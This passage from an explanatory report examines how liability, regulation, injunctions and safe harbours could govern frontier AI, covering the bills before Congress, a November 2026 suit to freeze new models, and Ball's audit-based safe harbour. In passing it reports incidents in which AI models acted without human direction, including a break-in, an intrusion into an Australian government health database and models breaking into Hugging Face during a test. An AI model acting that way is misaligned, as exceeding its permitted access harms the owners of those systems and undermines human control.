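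The 13-day delay shows that a government can review a model within a release cycle. It is unclear whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer, because the benchmark is classified and the administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a preference for broad executive discretion rather than ordinary rulemaking. Discretionary decisions, like jury verdicts, can be hard for developers to predict, but they come before release.

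### The bills before Congress

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
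| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act would do most to prevent harm before release, but a slow agency could delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. If approval took 90 days, OpenAI could not keep to its 76-day median cycle unless the agency reviewed several models at once. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, and OpenAI would release about seven models in that time.

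The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to Shavell's combination of regulation and liability. Evaluators inside the companies would narrow the gap between what the regulator knows and what developers know, and liability would give developers a reason to deal with dangers the evaluators missed.

### Asking a court to act before the harm

A court can also act in advance by granting an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. A preliminary injunction applies while the case is pending. In federal court, under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win and to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

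*Safety and Health Regulation* describes a railroad's objection to a mining method that could have collapsed the ground under its trains. The court issued an order in the railroad's favor because a later payment could not make up for lost lives. Such orders are infrequent, according to the same text.

Court orders can come quickly. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Defense Department's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. When Elon Musk asked a court to stop OpenAI's change of corporate structure, the judge took 95 days to refuse. At its current pace, OpenAI could release another model in that time.

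The requirement of likely harm is a serious obstacle to preventing a disaster by injunction. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough. The $10 trillion disaster in the earlier example had a 1 in 1,000 chance, so it was not likely in the ordinary sense. A legislature can write a rule about a small chance of an enormous loss, but a federal judge following *Winter* would probably have to refuse the injunction.

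Money is another obstacle to a preliminary injunction, because courts usually require the plaintiff who obtains one to put up security in case the order turns out to be wrong. If a halt would cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, few families or charities could provide enough, though judges have some freedom to set a lower amount.

### When the developer withdraws the model during the case

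Retiring a model can end a request for an injunction, though not a claim for damages. Federal courts dismiss a request as moot if an order would no longer make any practical difference. A developer could therefore replace the disputed model and argue that the request is moot.

A defendant that voluntarily stops the disputed conduct can have the case dismissed as moot only if it shows that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to start again, a standard the Supreme Court applied in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). OpenAI would have trouble meeting this standard in a dispute over GPT-4o, because it had already withdrawn the model from ChatGPT once and then brought it back.

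Courts can also decide a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and such disputes always end too soon for full review. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court treated two years as too short for full judicial review of a government contract. Top models with a known retirement date have a median time in service of about 16 months, so disputes over many of them would meet the time requirement. But plaintiffs must normally show that they themselves are likely to face the same problem again, which a bereaved family may be unable to do. California's courts have more freedom to decide moot questions of public importance.

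The safest course for plaintiffs is to ask for an order about the company's continuing practices, as the Raines did.

### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Because the request concerns future models, the companies could not make it moot by retiring old ones.

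The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek an injunction against unlawful or unfair business practices, but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, among the disputed practices. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue under this law. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the dangers of AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), which strengthens their argument.

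Proving that the companies broke the law will be harder. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups cite the July break-in and other incidents in which models acted without human direction, including an intrusion into an Australian government health database. They also quote the companies' leaders on the danger of catastrophe. These statements help show that the companies foresaw the risk, but not that all further development is unlawful. A judge may also think that legislators should decide whether to freeze a whole industry.

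If the court did grant the request for a freeze, a single order would reach further than any verdict over one model. That reach also gives a judge reason to hesitate, because the benefits the freeze would delay are hard to estimate. A narrower order, such as one against testing hacking agents without proper isolation, would better fit the evidence of past incidents.

### What a safety rule adds to a lawsuit

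A safety rule can give juries a standard before courts develop one. If a developer breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of injury the plaintiff suffered, many courts treat the breach as negligence in itself. In California, the breach instead creates a presumption that the developer failed to take care, which the developer can try to rebut. The plaintiff must belong to the group the law protects and still prove that the breach caused the injury. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, courts similarly presume that a product is defective if it doesn't meet certain safety requirements.

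Rules that apply before release address the objection that court guidance comes too late. In the earlier example about uncertain legal standards, a clear standard led the developer to test for four weeks even if judgments came late. A rule requiring four weeks of testing could have the same effect from the day it began.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A family suing over one death would struggle to show that the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury. The state's law on companion chatbots is more useful to such a family because it requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and allows people injured by a violation to sue. It took effect in January 2026, too late for the Raines to use in their lawsuit.

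Obeying a rule helps a developer in court less than breaking it hurts. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence, because the rule may be only a minimum. Legislators can change this, and federal law sometimes overrides state tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred many claims over medical devices that had passed the strictest federal review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over a drug warning label that federal regulators had approved.

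Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that making compliance a full defence can be worthwhile when an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the company, because the fear of lawsuits might otherwise keep a useful product off the market. They think compliance should only reduce the penalty in other cases. A full defence makes sense only if the regulator's review is good enough to replace the jury's. For example, a classified test of a model's hacking skills would be a poor reason to bar a suit over a chatbot's advice to a suicidal user.

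### Ball's safe harbour

Ball proposes a voluntary version of this exchange. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that joined and met the standards would receive a safe harbour from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would also stay liable for its own use of models, so the protection would not have covered OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face during a test.

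Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Nobody expects a phone company to compensate victims of phone fraud, because its network has too many uses for the company to be responsible for them all. But Ball acknowledges that many of the industries protected in this way are among the most heavily regulated in America. The comparison therefore supports a safe harbour only if the private standards are demanding.

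Private bodies could revise their standards without waiting for a legislature, but OpenAI would make about five releases between yearly audits. Auditors would therefore have to judge its procedures and trust it to apply them to each new model. The system would also need a law, a commission and licensed auditors, so setting it up could take as long as the laws in the earlier table.

Developers would choose their own auditor, and might prefer an undemanding one. To discourage this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a negligent auditor's licence, which would end the protection of every developer that auditor had certified. But if one auditor certified most of the industry, the commission might be afraid to take such a drastic step.

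Another problem, raised by Van der Merwe and colleagues, is that a developer protected by a safe harbour has less reason to do more than the standard requires, so safety practices could stop improving while the field is still learning what works. In the main example, extra safety tests were worth $21.4 million in avoided damages to a developer that expected to pay after three years, so it would buy them for $15 million. If all the claims were over misuse, a full safe harbour would reduce that value to zero, and the developer would skip the tests unless its auditor demanded them.

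Ball expects competition between auditors to produce better methods, but an auditor that discovers an expensive new precaution may lose clients by requiring it. He also suggests weaker versions of the protection that would preserve more of the incentive. The protection could end above a set level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage, or a certified developer could receive only a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut. If that presumption halved the chance of liability, the tests would be worth $10.7 million to the developer, which would still skip them at $15 million but would pay for a $10 million precaution.

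A softer safe harbour would suit frontier AI better than a full one while standards are immature. Legislators could also make the protection expire unless the auditor had recently updated its standards, so that a developer could not rely for years on tests designed for older models.

### The four systems compared

| System | Speed | Information needed | Harms covered | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
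| Liability | About 2 to 8 years from release to final judgment, though the threat exists from the start | What happened in a particular case, and whether better care would have prevented it | Injuries that victims can trace and prove, up to what the developer can pay | Late guidance, and weak deterrence of the largest disasters |
| Insurance | A new price each year | The likely number and size of future claims | Whatever insurers agree to cover, up to the policy limit | Insurers exclude or misprice unfamiliar risks |
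| Regulation | One to five years for recent laws, then immediate for each new model; three days for one emergency order | Which dangers are coming and which precautions work | Any harm the law addresses, including disasters nobody could pay for | Rules that never pass, go out of date or carry trivial penalties; arbitrary emergency orders |
| Injunctions | Weeks or months for a preliminary order | Evidence before the harm that it is likely | Harm that money cannot repair | Judges rarely stop an activity over a small chance of disaster |
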